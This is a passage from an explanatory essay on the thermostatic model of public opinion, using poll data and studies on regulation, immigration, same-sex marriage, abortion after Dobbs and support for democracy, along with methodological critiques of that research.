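There are other possible reasons why mood did not turn against Biden. Much of the pandemic's emergency aid began under Trump and expired under Biden, so people responding to spending had some reason to want more of it. The pandemic may also have raised P* by making people want government to protect them more. Fleisher suggested to Stimson that Trump was hardly a champion of small government, so voters might no longer learn as much about economic policy from the old party labels. Stimson was unpersuaded, but less informative labels would help explain why mood did not turn.

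The latest series on Stimson's *Data* page ends in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Republicans have since lost the lead they held on economic policy before his second term. In July 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of Americans agreed with the Democrats on the issue and 36% with the Republicans. The thermostatic model predicts a shift in this direction, but people can lose confidence in a party's economic policy without wanting government to do more.

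## Does the pattern hold for regulation and immigration?

Researchers can take the policy level, P, from a budget each year, but regulation has no equivalent figure. Counting rules can mislead, because a government can issue forty minor rules one year and a single rule that transforms an industry the next, or keep the same rules and stop enforcing them. To test whether opinion moves against regulation, researchers first need a proxy for how much regulation there is.

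The simplest substitute is a count of rules. A plain count gives a paperwork rule the same weight as a rule that closes power stations, so researchers often count only rules with a large expected effect on the economy. Others build indices that score how strict laws are, for example by how hard they make it to get a residence permit. An index measures what the law requires but can miss what officials do. Studies of immigration often use the number of asylum seekers, which also depends on wars abroad. Pollsters tend to compare opinion under Democratic and Republican presidents, assuming that Democrats add rules and Republicans remove them. As with policy mood, that comparison cannot separate a response to policy from a response to the president's party.

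### Does government regulate business too much?

Since 1993, Gallup has asked Americans whether the government regulates business and industry too much, too little or about the right amount. Jones and Saad (2013), in *Gallup Poll Social Series*, list the results alongside two earlier *Los Angeles Times* polls. The table adds later Gallup readings and shows net support for more regulation.

| Poll | President | Too much (%) | Too little (%) | Net support |
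|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1981 | Reagan | 54 | 18 | −36 |
| April 1991 | George H. W. Bush | 27 | 29 | +2 |
| Early September 2001 | George W. Bush | 41 | 17 | −24 |
| February 2002 | George W. Bush | 28 | 30 | +2 |
| 2008 | George W. Bush | 38 | 27 | −11 |
| 2009 | Obama | 45 | 24 | −21 |
| 2011 | Obama | 50 | 24 | −26 |
| 2018 | Trump | 39 | 25 | −14 |
| 2021 | Biden | 43 | 25 | −18 |

The 1980s fit the thermostatic model. Jimmy Carter signed a law deregulating the airlines in 1978, and Ronald Reagan then loosened controls on other parts of the economy (Gallup 2025). The share of Americans who thought there was too much regulation halved between 1981 and 1991. But two polls ten years apart are weak evidence that deregulation caused the drop, and the collapse of many savings banks in the late 1980s may have made people want stricter rules.

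Obama's presidency also fits the pattern in direction, but less clearly in timing. Swift (2017), in *Americans' Views on Government Regulation Remain Steady*, notes that Obama enacted more economically significant regulations than George W. Bush, including the Dodd-Frank Act on banking and parts of the Affordable Care Act. Congress passed both laws in 2010, but the share of people answering "too much" had already risen 7 points by early September 2009, more than half of its climb to the 2011 peak. People may have been reacting to the government's rescue of banks and carmakers, or assuming that a Democrat would regulate more.

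Under Trump the change came later. *Americans Worry Less About Government Regulation* (Norman, 2018) reports that the share of Americans who said there was too much regulation slipped only from 47% to 45% in his first year, then fell to 39% in 2018. Rolling back rules takes time, so we would expect a delay if people respond to policy, whereas a response to the new president's party should have come at once.

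Opinion can also move sharply without any change in regulation. The share of respondents who said there was too much regulation dropped 13 points in the five months around the attacks of September 11, 2001, more than in the first year of any new president since. Swift attributes the drop to a rally in support of government. A shift of a few points when a new president takes office is therefore weak evidence of a thermostatic response by itself.

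The answers by party partly fit the thermostatic model. Between 2020 and 2021, as Biden replaced Trump, the figures in Gallup's *Americans Revert to Favoring Reduced Government Role* (2021) imply that net support for more regulation fell by 9 points among Republicans and by 5 points among both independents and Democrats. The model predicts that all three groups should move in the same direction. But the share of Democrats who saw too much regulation also fell, from 16% to 11%, and the model doesn't explain why someone who found regulation excessive under Trump would be content with more of it under Biden. Some Democrats may have trusted Biden to regulate well.

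Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth (2026), in *Federalism Part 1*, found stronger signs of party loyalty when they pooled American surveys on regulation from 1974 to 2025 and controlled for unemployment, consumer confidence and which party held Congress. Under Republican presidents, Republicans were less likely to see too much regulation and more likely to see too little, which fits both loyalty and a response to deregulation. Democrats were more likely to see too much regulation under a Republican president than under a Democrat (41% against 30%), and about equally likely to see too little under either. If Republican presidents deregulate, the rise in Democrats seeing too much regulation is the opposite of a thermostatic response.

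Democrats may have had different rules in mind. The surveys that Goldberg and colleagues collected cover public school curricula as well as banks and technology companies. A Democrat who wants tighter banking rules might still object to a Republican administration's influence over schools. A question about "regulation" can measure how people feel about the regulator as well as how much regulation they want.

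### Coding immigration laws in Europe

Hartzell (2025), in *Era of mass migration*, measured rules more directly. Her team read immigration bills and classified each as supportive of immigrants, restrictive or neutral. She then compared the bills proposed in Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands with estimates of public opinion in each country. If people respond thermostatically to legislation, they should become more negative about immigration after legislators propose supportive bills. Hartzell found little evidence that they do, though earlier American research she cites found a thermostatic response on the environment.

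Some of the coding required fine judgments. For example, the team classified a 2016 Belgian bill to strip convicted terrorists of citizenship as neutral because it mainly concerned criminal justice. A bigger problem is that Hartzell counted proposals rather than enacted laws, because so few immigration bills become law. Failed bills don't change policy, so her result is good evidence that Europeans don't react much to what parties propose, but weaker evidence about how they react when the rules change.

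Studies that use asylum numbers find more of a response. Van Hauwaert's *Immigration as a thermostat* combined more than 500 series of survey questions from 13 western European countries between 1980 and 2017. It found only suggestive evidence that opinion responds to policy, and a stronger tendency for policy to follow opinion. *Public responsiveness and the macro-origins of immigration opinions across Western Europe* (Van Hauwaert and Vegetti, 2025) found a thermostatic response to policy, and that arrivals of foreigners other than asylum seekers made opinion more restrictive.

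Immigration can rise even as the rules get stricter. Hartzell points out that immigration to Belgium rose by about 17% between 2014 and 2015, while a law passed in 2015 gave the government more power to withdraw refugee status. A researcher would record Belgium as more open that year based on arrivals, but stricter based on that law. People who see more immigrants arriving may want tighter controls even if the government has just tightened them.

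### The American swing on immigration

Gallup measures relative preference by asking Americans whether immigration should be kept at its present level, increased or decreased. The share wanting less immigration fell from 38% in 2016 to 28% in 2020, over Trump's first term. It then rose under Biden and fell again after Trump returned to office, according to Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

| Year | Want less immigration (%) | Want more immigration (%) | Call immigration a good thing (%) | Favor hiring significantly more border agents (%) | Favor deporting all immigrants living in the US illegally (%) |
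|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 33 | 75 | – | – |
| 2022 | 38 | 27 | 70 | – | – |
| 2023 | 41 | 26 | 68 | – | – |
| 2024 | 55 | 16 | 64 | 76 | 47 |
| 2025 | 30 | 26 | 79 | 59 | 38 |
| 2026 | 29 | 31 | 73 | 49 | 39 |

The president's party cannot explain the whole rise. Biden was president during the first four of these polls, yet the share wanting less immigration grew by 24 points over that period, including 14 in the final year. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* (2025) attributes the rise to a surge in illegal border crossings. Republican campaigning before the 2024 election may have added to it.

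The fall in 2025 is harder to explain because several things changed at once. Illegal crossings dropped sharply, the government suspended refugee programs, and a Republican took office promising mass deportation. The changes within each party rule out some simpler explanations.

| Share wanting less immigration (%) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 88 | 48 | 48 |
| Independents | 51 | 30 | 25 |
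| Democrats | 28 | 16 | 19 |

The share of Republicans who wanted less immigration fell by 40 points in a year, which would not have happened if they had simply adopted Trump's position. Objections to his methods cannot explain a drop that large either, since 85% of Republicans approved of his handling of immigration in June 2025. Many of them probably thought he was dealing with the problem, perhaps because they had heard that crossings were down, or because they assumed that a president they trusted would bring them down. Crossings did fall, so we cannot distinguish between these two explanations using the polls.

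Objections to the methods are a more plausible explanation among Democrats and independents. Only 2% of Democrats and 28% of independents approved of Trump's handling of the issue, and those two groups account for most of the fall in support for deporting everyone in the country illegally. The drop in crossings does not explain that fall well, because stopping new arrivals does not remove people already in the country. But support was unusually high in 2024, at 47%, and by 2025 it had returned to roughly its 2019 level of 37%, so part of the fall may only have been the end of a temporary rise.

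By 2026, support for more border agents had fallen to 49%, below the 75% recorded in January 2019, when only 31% of Americans wanted less immigration. Border crossings had already fallen sharply by the June 2025 poll, so that decline explains the initial 17-point drop in support better than the 10-point drop that followed. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* (2026) attributes the later drop to a decline in strong support among Republicans and independents.

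Between 2025 and 2026, support for hiring "significantly more" agents fell by 10 points, while support for deporting all immigrants who are in the country illegally barely moved. We would expect this if people saw enforcement increasing and their preferred level stayed about the same. Someone who wants a well-staffed border can favor hiring significantly more agents one year and oppose it the next because enforcement has grown in the meantime. Deporting all immigrants who are in the country illegally is a fixed goal, so growing enforcement gives its supporters less reason to change their answer. If growing anger at the methods had been the main cause, support for deportation should have fallen too.

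### The partial reversal in 2026

The share of Americans calling immigration a good thing fell from 79% to 73% in 2026. Among Republicans it fell 14 points to 50%, after rising 25 points the year before. Yet the share wanting less immigration stayed at 48% among Republicans and fell by one point among all Americans.

The two answers can diverge because the questions measure different things. Asking whether immigration is good for the country comes closer to measuring P*, the preferred level. If Republicans came to want fewer immigrants and also believed that fewer were coming, their demand for less immigration could have stayed the same. The divergence could also be due to sampling error. Gallup interviewed 1,001 people in 2026, and a national drop of 6 points is only slightly larger than the difference chance could produce between two polls of about that size.

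Gallup suggests Republicans softened in 2025 because they felt their party was addressing the problem, but it did not test this. An experiment could give some respondents the latest figures for border crossings and others those for arrests and deportations, then ask both groups whether they want more enforcement. A difference between the groups would help show whether people respond to fewer arrivals or to how the government enforces the law.

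### Britain

British researchers had tested the thermostatic model on immigration well before the American swing. *The public thermostat, political responsiveness and error-correction* (Jennings, 2009) compared public opinion with the government's record on border control and asylum from 1994 to 2007. According to Hartzell, it found a thermostatic response to asylum decisions. In 2015, Robert Ford and colleagues also linked more open British immigration policies to more restrictive public opinion.

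Later British opinion fits the pattern less neatly. The National Centre for Social Research's *Immigration* (2024) describes two decades of high migration, despite repeated government promises to reduce it. Yet *A new consensus*, by the British think tank IPPR, found that the public became much more positive about immigration over the decade to 2022. If people had responded only to the number of arrivals, high migration should not have made them more welcoming. The 2016 vote to leave the European Union may have convinced some people that the government would regain control of immigration, even before new rules took effect in 2021. The public's preferred level of immigration may also have risen.

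Migration then increased sharply under the new rules. By 2025, 57% of the public supported reducing immigration in principle, according to *Noise and nuance* (2025), a report by the think tank British Future. This is consistent with a thermostatic response, although a single figure cannot show how far opinion had moved. But only one in three people wanted cuts across the board, and most did not want fewer international students. A government could therefore reduce total arrivals and still leave many people dissatisfied if it cut the groups they wanted to keep.

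In *Changing Attitudes, Changing Coalitions*, Ford describes a recurring cycle in Britain. Economic pressure and international commitments lead governments to accept more immigration than most voters say they want. Far-right politicians win support from voters hostile to immigration, mainstream politicians impose new controls, and voters turn to other issues until the cycle starts again. The controls may end the pressure on politicians without giving voters the level of immigration they want, because people can stop paying attention to an issue they are still unhappy about.

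## Do people turn against social reforms once they are enacted?

Before the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, some commentators warned that doing so would turn the public against gay rights. Even Ruth Bader Ginsburg, one of the Court's most liberal justices, worried about this, as Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) recall in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*.

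The thermostatic model predicts that people will stop asking for more change once a reform gives them what they want, which is milder than turning against it. For someone who thinks same-sex couples should be able to marry, legalization reduces the desire for more change (R) to zero but leaves the preferred policy (P*) the same. Surveys on social reforms usually ask what the law should be, which is closer to P*. If people respond only thermostatically, their answers should therefore be the same before and after the reform. If the answers change, the reform or something else has changed what people want.

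In an earlier summary of their research, *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (2015), Bishin and colleagues define backlash as a large and lasting turn of opinion against a policy or group after an event that threatens the existing order. Legitimation is a shift toward acceptance of a position because a respected institution has adopted it. The political scientist Robert Dahl suggested in 1957 that the Supreme Court could legitimate a policy because Americans associate the Court with the Constitution. A reform may also have no effect on opinion, for example if it only writes into law a change that most people had already accepted.

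| Outcome | The public as a whole | People who opposed the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Backlash | Support falls and stays down | They become more hostile, and others join them |
| Legitimation | Support rises | Some of them come to accept it |
| No effect | Support continues on its earlier path | They neither soften nor harden |

Average opinion can stay flat even when a reform has changed people's views, because opponents may become more hostile while supporters become warmer. Political scientists call this divergence polarization. A good test therefore has to measure likely opponents' views separately.

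### Same-sex marriage

Bishin and colleagues recruited 2,402 people online and gave each person one of four invented news stories, chosen at random. Two reported that Oregon had legalized same-sex marriage, one through its courts and the other through its legislature. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. The researchers then asked how warmly people felt toward gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. They found no sign that the stories about gay rights made people more hostile, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favor social hierarchies.

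They also tested a real change. In June 2013 the Supreme Court cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California and struck down most of the Defense of Marriage Act, which had denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In the following days they repeated the gun-control version of their survey with new respondents and found opinion much the same as before the rulings. But a survey taken that soon cannot detect a reaction that builds slowly. Most people who read about Oregon also had little at stake there.

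Flores and Barclay (2016), in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, followed the same Americans over the period of the 2013 rulings. Anti-gay attitudes fell most in states that introduced same-sex marriage during that time, and there was little sign of backlash or polarization. But a state may legalize same-sex marriage because its residents are already becoming more accepting, in which case attitudes there would have improved faster anyway. Flores and Barclay accept that this explanation fits their results about as well as legitimation, in which legalization itself makes people more accepting.

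*Rights for Same-Sex Couples and Public Attitudes Toward Gays and Lesbians* (Abou-Chadi and Finnigan, 2019) combined eight rounds of the European Social Survey with the dates of national laws. Attitudes toward gay people improved where countries introduced same-sex marriage and worsened where they banned it, so opinion moved toward the law in both cases. Attitudes also worsened where countries created registered partnerships, a separate legal status for same-sex couples, especially among less educated and nonreligious people. Abou-Chadi and Finnigan argue that marriage extends an existing right to gay couples, while a partnership law singles them out as a group receiving new benefits.

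The finding on partnerships is shaky. In *Relationship Recognition for Same-Sex Couples and Attitudes Toward LGBT People*, Carpenter (2017) used Gallup surveys of European countries from 2007 to 2016 and found that attitudes improved after both partnership and marriage laws, though more consistently after marriage laws. The two studies agree about marriage.

It is less clear that these laws win over opponents. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* used World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014, including countries outside Europe, and found that the laws raised acceptance only among people who were already generally supportive. This suggests that average opinion can become more favorable after a reform even if its opponents don't change their minds.

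### States that had the reform imposed on them

The best evidence of a hostile reaction comes from American states that had not legalized same-sex marriage themselves. Eugene Ofosu, Eric Hehman and colleagues used about a million responses, collected over 12 years, to a website that measures people's biases. McGill University's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* (2019) reports that anti-gay bias was steady or falling before states legalized same-sex marriage, and fell about twice as fast afterward. In the 15 states that had not legalized it by June 2015, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling.

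People in those states may have resented an outside court overruling them. But these states also had the least support for same-sex marriage, so a law passed by their own legislatures might have caused the same reaction. The ruling could also have changed who chose to visit the website. Bishin and colleagues would not count an immediate rise alone as backlash, because their definition requires the change to last.

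National support for same-sex marriage kept growing for years after the ruling. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), it rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023. It has since slipped to 65%, with most of the decline among Republicans.

| Share who favor legal same-sex marriage (%) | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 87 | 87 |
| Independents | 73 | 67 |
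| Republicans | 55 | 37 |

The 18-point fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage is too large to be due to chance. Gallup interviews different people each year, so some of the fall could come from supporters leaving the party. But that cannot explain all of it, because support also fell nationally, and switching parties would not lower the national figure.

The decline in Republican support for same-sex marriage is hard to attribute to the 2015 ruling, because it began only after support reached a majority in 2021, six years later. The decline also doesn't look like a reaction to the president's party, since support kept edging down after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. It interrupts the steady movement toward liberal views that researchers had seen on gay rights, which they class as a cultural-shift issue.

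Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders campaigned against diversity programs. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021), a book by Bishin and colleagues, makes an argument that fits this pattern. It argues that what looks like public backlash against gay rights is better explained by political and religious leaders, mainly white evangelicals, who mobilize opposition for their own ends. However, the book came out before most of the decline among Republicans, and the fact that the campaign and the decline coincided does not show whether Republican leaders led their voters or followed them.

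### Abortion after *Dobbs*

In June 2022, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right, and let states ban abortion. Thirteen states now have near-total bans, according to *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion* (Hogenboom-Jones, 2026).

Gallup asks about abortion every May. In 2022, a draft of the Supreme Court ruling overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked shortly before most of the interviews, so that year's poll shows how people reacted to the news.

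| May of | Legal in all or most circumstances (%) | Legal in only a few or none (%) | Call themselves "pro-choice" (%) | Find abortion morally acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 60 | 46 | 42 |
| 2020 | 43 | 55 | 48 | 44 |
| 2021 | 45 | 52 | 49 | 47 |
| 2022 | 53 | 45 | 55 | 52 |
| 2023 | 47 | 49 | 52 | 52 |
| 2024 | 51 | 45 | 54 | 54 |
| 2025 | 49 | 48 | 51 | 49 |
| 2026 | 48 | 49 | 53 | 49 |

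Opinion moved against the ruling before any state could enforce it, much as opinion on defense spending responds before the money reaches the armed forces. Hogenboom-Jones concludes that the shift has lasted, but that depends on the starting point. Support for legal abortion in all or most circumstances averaged 42% from 2017 to 2021 and 49% from 2023 to 2026. But support was already rising before the leak, and the 2026 figure is only 3 points above 2021's, which could easily be due to chance.

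The same poll recorded an earlier rise when *Roe* seemed to be in danger. The share of Americans who wanted abortion to be legal under any circumstances grew from 24% in 1988 to 34% in July 1992. Between those polls, the Court allowed states to restrict abortion more tightly, but in June 1992 it upheld the core of *Roe*. By August 1997 the share had fallen to 22%. This looks thermostatic, although the figure stayed above 30% until 1995, so if the 1992 ruling reassured people, it did so slowly.

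Since *Dobbs*, voters have mostly supported abortion rights in state ballot measures, including in several Republican states. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports that the abortion-rights side won in Missouri, Nevada and Virginia in November 2026 and lost in Idaho. Virginians added a right to reproductive freedom to their constitution. Missourians, who had legalized abortion two years earlier, rejected an amendment that would have banned most abortions again.

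These votes show where majorities stand, but not how far opinion has moved, because those states did not vote on the same measures before *Dobbs*. Missouri's result is also hard to interpret because the amendment combined the abortion ban with a ban on transgender treatment for minors, and opponents called it misleading (Rosenbaum 2026, *Missourians reject ballot proposal that would have re-imposed an abortion ban*).

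### Against a ruling first, then toward it

Studies of one ruling at a time cannot show how the public usually responds to the Court. Ura (2014), in *Backlash and Legitimation*, looked for a general pattern by comparing Supreme Court rulings with the public's policy mood from 1956 to 2009. He counted the rulings that made the front page of the *New York Times*, subtracted the conservative ones from the liberal ones each year, and kept a running total relative to the average year. His estimates give this equation:

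```
change in mood = 19.49
               − 0.28 × last year's mood
               − 0.09 × change in the running total this year
               + 0.02 × last year's running total
               + terms for new laws, inflation and unemployment
```

The two terms for rulings have opposite signs, so one equation can contain both a thermostatic response and legitimation. An extra liberal ruling pushes mood 0.09 points in the conservative direction once, in the year it happens. But the running total stays one ruling higher from then on, so the positive term pushes mood slightly in the liberal direction every following year. The term for last year's mood limits this shift by closing 28% of the remaining gap between mood and its eventual level each year. Ura calculates that mood settles 0.09 points more liberal than before the ruling.

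| Years after the ruling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one liberal ruling on mood | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.08 |

The equation is based on the assumption that the public treats liberal and conservative rulings alike, so conservative rulings have the same effects in the opposite direction. The effects are small, and the Court's rulings in a typical year move mood by about half a point. Rulings that did not make the front page had no reliable effect. By contrast, each important liberal law passed by Congress eventually made mood 0.26 points more conservative, and mood did not recover later.

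Ura calls the initial movement "backlash", but Bishin and colleagues would not, because it fades within two years. It is closer to an ordinary thermostatic response. Suppose the public's preferred level of liberal policy (P*) is 100 and actual policy (P) is 90, so the demand for more (R) is 10. A liberal ruling raises P to 100, and R drops to zero. If the Court's authority then gradually persuades people, P* may rise to 112, which leaves R at 12, higher than it began.

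In this example, P* has to rise by more than the ruling changed policy, so the Court would have to be very persuasive. This explanation is more plausible because the mood index does not measure only R. Answers to its questions about what government should do can become more liberal with any rise in P*.

An older study supports Ura's timing. Thomas Marshall compared polls from before and after 18 rulings, with varying lengths of time between the polls. His estimates imply that a ruling initially pushes opinion 7.4 points away from the Court's position, and that opinion then moves 2.2 points toward it each year. After a little more than three years, opinion is closer to the Court's position than it was before the ruling.

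Still, Ura estimated ten parameters from only 54 years of data. His results were similar when he checked whether the Court was following the public, but changing social norms could also have moved both the justices and the public in the same direction over decades. That shared trend could look like legitimation even if the Court's decisions did not change public opinion.

*Dobbs* does not fit the average pattern well. By Ura's timing, resistance to a 2022 ruling should have faded by 2024 and turned into movement toward the Court by 2025. Support for legal abortion has slipped from its peak, but it remains at or above its level before the draft opinion leaked. Ura studied general mood, and opinion on a single issue can move differently. He also regarded *Dobbs* as unusual. In the Niskanen Center's *Will Supreme Court opinions provoke public backlash*, he doubted that the Court's next rulings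 would provoke nearly as strong a reaction.

### Why marriage and abortion differ

Part of the answer is that abortion law can be more or less restrictive, and the public wants something in the middle. Gallup's *Where Do Americans Stand on Abortion?* (2024) reports that most Americans opposed overturning *Roe*, but that majorities also think abortion should generally be illegal after the first three months of pregnancy. Someone with both views would have wanted somewhat tighter rules under *Roe*, which protected abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb, but would want looser rules under a near-total ban. *Dobbs* could therefore reverse the direction of change many people want (R) without changing the policy they prefer (P*).

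This can also explain why answers changed on a question about what the law should be. "Most" and "only a few" circumstances are vague, and people may judge them against current law. Someone who wants abortion to be legal in the first three months of pregnancy could call that "only a few" circumstances under *Roe* and "most" under a ban. Marriage leaves less room for this, because a couple can either marry or not.

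The public's preferred level was also rising on same-sex marriage. Support grew by 44 points in 26 years, so a thermostatic response of a few points would have been hard to see. Abortion opinion has fluctuated since 1975 without a similar rise, which made the shift in 2022 easier to detect.

People may also react differently to losing a right than to gaining one, because they may not think much about a right until someone threatens it. Those who stand to lose the most should react most strongly. Hogenboom-Jones finds that *Dobbs* changed women's views more than men's. By 2026, 55% of women and 38% of men wanted abortion to be legal in all or most circumstances. The European bans on same-sex marriage may have met less resistance because they took away no right that same-sex couples already had.

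But loss cannot be the only difference, because *Roe* granted a right and the public did not become more supportive of abortion. Ura cites research by Charles Franklin and Liane Kosaki, who found that in the year after the ruling, Catholics became more opposed and Protestants more supportive, but overall support did not rise.

Perceived harm to other people may explain why legalizing abortion and legalizing same-sex marriage had different results. Opponents of abortion believe that it ends a child's life, so they see legal abortion as doing harm every year. Some opponents of same-sex marriage predicted that it would weaken marriage between men and women. Dinno and Whitney (2013), in *Same Sex Marriage and the Perceived Assault on Opposite Sex Marriage*, tested this with state marriage rates from 1989 to 2009 and found no significant effect, immediate or long-term. Opponents who expected harm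 to their own marriages would have seen none. Same-sex couples who married also gained a stake in keeping the law, as people do when they benefit from a spending program.

A reform can lose support even among people it does not burden. Same-sex marriage imposed no new burden on Republicans after 2022, yet their support for it fell by a third in four years.

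## How could these findings be wrong?

### Does the question build in the answer?

A skeptic could argue that asking people whether they want more or less policy than now guarantees a thermostatic result. If policy rises and the preferred level stays the same, relative preference has to fall.

Asking people whether they want more or less spending than now picks up a change in spending only if they know the current level. Suppose their preferred level stays at 110 while spending rises from 100 to 120. People who notice the increase go from wanting 10 more to wanting 10 less, while those who still believe spending is 100 continue to want 10 more. If nobody knew the current level, the answers would reflect preferred levels, guesses or the latest slogan, and we would have no reason to expect a link with the budget.

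The wording was also the same for every program, yet Wlezien found a strong response to the defense budget and none to the budget for big cities. If the wording alone produced the response, it should have produced one for big cities too.

The question's wording may still exaggerate how closely opinions on different programs move together. Van Hauwaert and colleagues suggest that the link could be weaker if the question made people weigh programs against each other or against taxes.

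The model's prediction is also easy to satisfy. Polls measure opinion in percentages and budgets measure policy in dollars, so Wlezien could predict only that the estimated effect of policy on relative preference would be negative. If both were measured in the same units, researchers could check whether one extra unit of policy lowers relative preference by exactly one unit.

### Polls taken at the wrong time

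In *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, Hartley and Russett (1992) mainly asked whether public opinion moved the American military budget. They found that it did, though less than Soviet military spending did. They also looked for signs that the government manipulated opinion and found none. Wlezien reads their results as showing no thermostatic response either, and he attributes this partly to the way they averaged each year's polls.

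Averaging can hide a response. In a hypothetical example, Congress votes in the fall of year 1 for a large increase the next year, then reverses it in the fall of year 2, and opinion reacts by December each time.

| Net support | Spring | Summer | Early fall | December | Average for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +20 | +20 | +20 | −10 | +12.5 |
| Year 2 | −10 | −10 | −10 | +20 | −2.5 |
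| Year 3 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

Net support fell by 30 points after the increase, but the yearly averages show a fall of only 15. The choice of year can distort the result even more. The increase is in the budget for year 2, so a researcher who expects opinion to respond a year after the budget would look at year 3 and find that support rose by 22.5 points. Wlezien says that Hartley and Russett also did not test for a response to the current year's appropriations.

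Wlezien's reply is convincing for defense, because the December polls show that the response came when he says it did. But it also shows how much the result depends on the timing a researcher assumes. In a policy area where nobody knows when people hear about the budget, a researcher could try several delays and report only the one that supported the theory.

### Few years and shared trends

Wlezien based his defense estimate on fifteen years of data. When he added three earlier years, the estimate shrank from −2.70 to −2.26 but was just as reliable. For social programs, he left out one year at a time and found the response every time. Van Hauwaert and colleagues still found a response to total social spending in a much longer series, from the General Social Survey, which asked its spending question 31 times between 1973 and 2019.

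Two things that both change steadily will look connected even if they are unrelated, and a longer series does not solve this problem. If spending on a program rises every year while support for it falls because an older generation is dying out, the two will be strongly negatively correlated even if nobody has noticed the spending increase. Comparing yearly changes is safer, because it tests whether support falls faster in the years when spending rises faster.

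Wlezien analyzed changes rather than levels, on the theory that opinion stays put until something moves it. He also tried a method that accounts for levels and got similar results. Van Hauwaert and colleagues specified their model in levels, and social spending and national income both rose over the period they studied, so shared trends are a greater risk in their analysis.

Changes in net support are noisier than levels. Suppose 30% of 1,500 respondents say "too little" and 30% say "too much". Sampling error typically throws net support off by about 2 points, and the difference between two such polls by nearly 3. This hardly matters for defense, where net support has swung by tens of points. But 10% growth in the total social budget moves net support by less than 2 points, so the response in any one year is smaller than the noise.

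Wlezien's 75 program-years help average out noise, but they contain only fifteen different values of total social spending, because the programs share the same total budget each year. Support for the programs also tends to rise and fall together. The estimate is therefore probably less certain than its small standard error would indicate.

### Could something else move both?

A third factor can create a false thermostatic response only if it pushes policy and demand in opposite directions. A war scare usually raises both the military budget and the public's demand for defense, which hides a thermostatic response. A president who exaggerates a threat may have the same effect. Witko, in *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending*, tries to separate how events affect opinion from how political leaders' reactions to those events affect it.

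Recessions are a bigger problem for the findings on welfare. When people lose their jobs, more of them qualify for benefits, so welfare spending rises without any new decision. If Durr is right, Americans also become less liberal as they grow more pessimistic about the economy. A recession would then raise welfare spending and lower support for more of it, even if nobody had noticed the increase.

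This problem is less likely to affect Wlezien's 1995 study, which used the amounts Congress appropriated, left out unemployment insurance and controlled for economic expectations. It is more likely to affect Soroka and Wlezien's 2004 study, which used the money governments actually spent and had a measure of economic conditions that worked poorly.

A short crisis could also make the public appear to respond to policy when it isn't doing so. Wlezien's argument that politicians who follow opinion cannot create this appearance holds only if spending and demand rise in the same year. If a crisis raises demand for defense spending, Congress votes more money, and the public then calms down for reasons unrelated to the budget, demand would fall just after the increase, as it would if people were responding to the budget.

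Smith attributes much of the drop in support for defense spending in the early 1980s to the fading shock of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Wlezien's control for dislike of the Soviet Union should catch some of this effect, and his result holds when 1981 and 1982 are excluded. A fading crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the public's whole response to policy, but it could make that response look larger than it was.

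### What happens when people learn the facts?

Experiments can avoid most of these problems. If researchers decide at random who learns a fact about policy, differences in opinion between the groups should come from the fact or from chance. KFF's foreign aid survey instead compared people's answers before and after they heard the true figure, within one interview. Demand for cuts fell sharply, but some respondents may have guessed which answer the interviewer expected.

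Researchers in Sweden have run survey experiments on private companies' share of publicly funded welfare services, such as schools and care for the elderly. They gave people facts about four areas, two where the private share had grown and two where it had stayed about the same. The researchers expected people to become less favorable to further privatization only in the areas where the private share had grown.

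Opinion changed in most of the four areas, so it must have changed in at least one where the private share had been steady. People may have been reacting to the size of the private share, whether or not it had recently grown. That would still support the idea that demand depends on what people think they have. The shift against privatization was strongest on the center-left, which widened the gap between left and right.

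These experiments show that new information about policy can change demand, but not that people pick up such information in ordinary life. Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, acknowledge that earlier research had offered no direct evidence that they do. A better test would be to interview the same people before and after a real budget vote, and ask what they thought had happened to spending and whether they wanted more.

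### The dispute over support for democracy

*In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2020) argued that support for democracy is thermostatic, meaning that people value democracy less as they get more of it and value it more when they start to lose it. In Venezuela, for example, support for democracy rose as Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions. Many political scientists have long thought the opposite, that democracy builds its own support because people who live with free elections and civil liberties learn to value them.

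Claassen drew on 1,391 national surveys, but they used 52 different questions and left many gaps between years. He estimated support for democracy in each country and year with a statistical model, on the assumption that support changes gradually. He then compared the estimates for 135 countries with yearly ratings of how democratic each country was.

Claassen's equation distinguishes between the two theories. If support for democracy is thermostatic, it should fall in a year when democracy increases, but if democracy creates its own demand, support should grow over time in countries that are already more democratic. Claassen found that support reliably fell when democracy increased, and found little evidence that it grew in more democratic countries. Support fell after governments strengthened individual rights and the checks on leaders' power, while improvements in elections had no clear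 effect.

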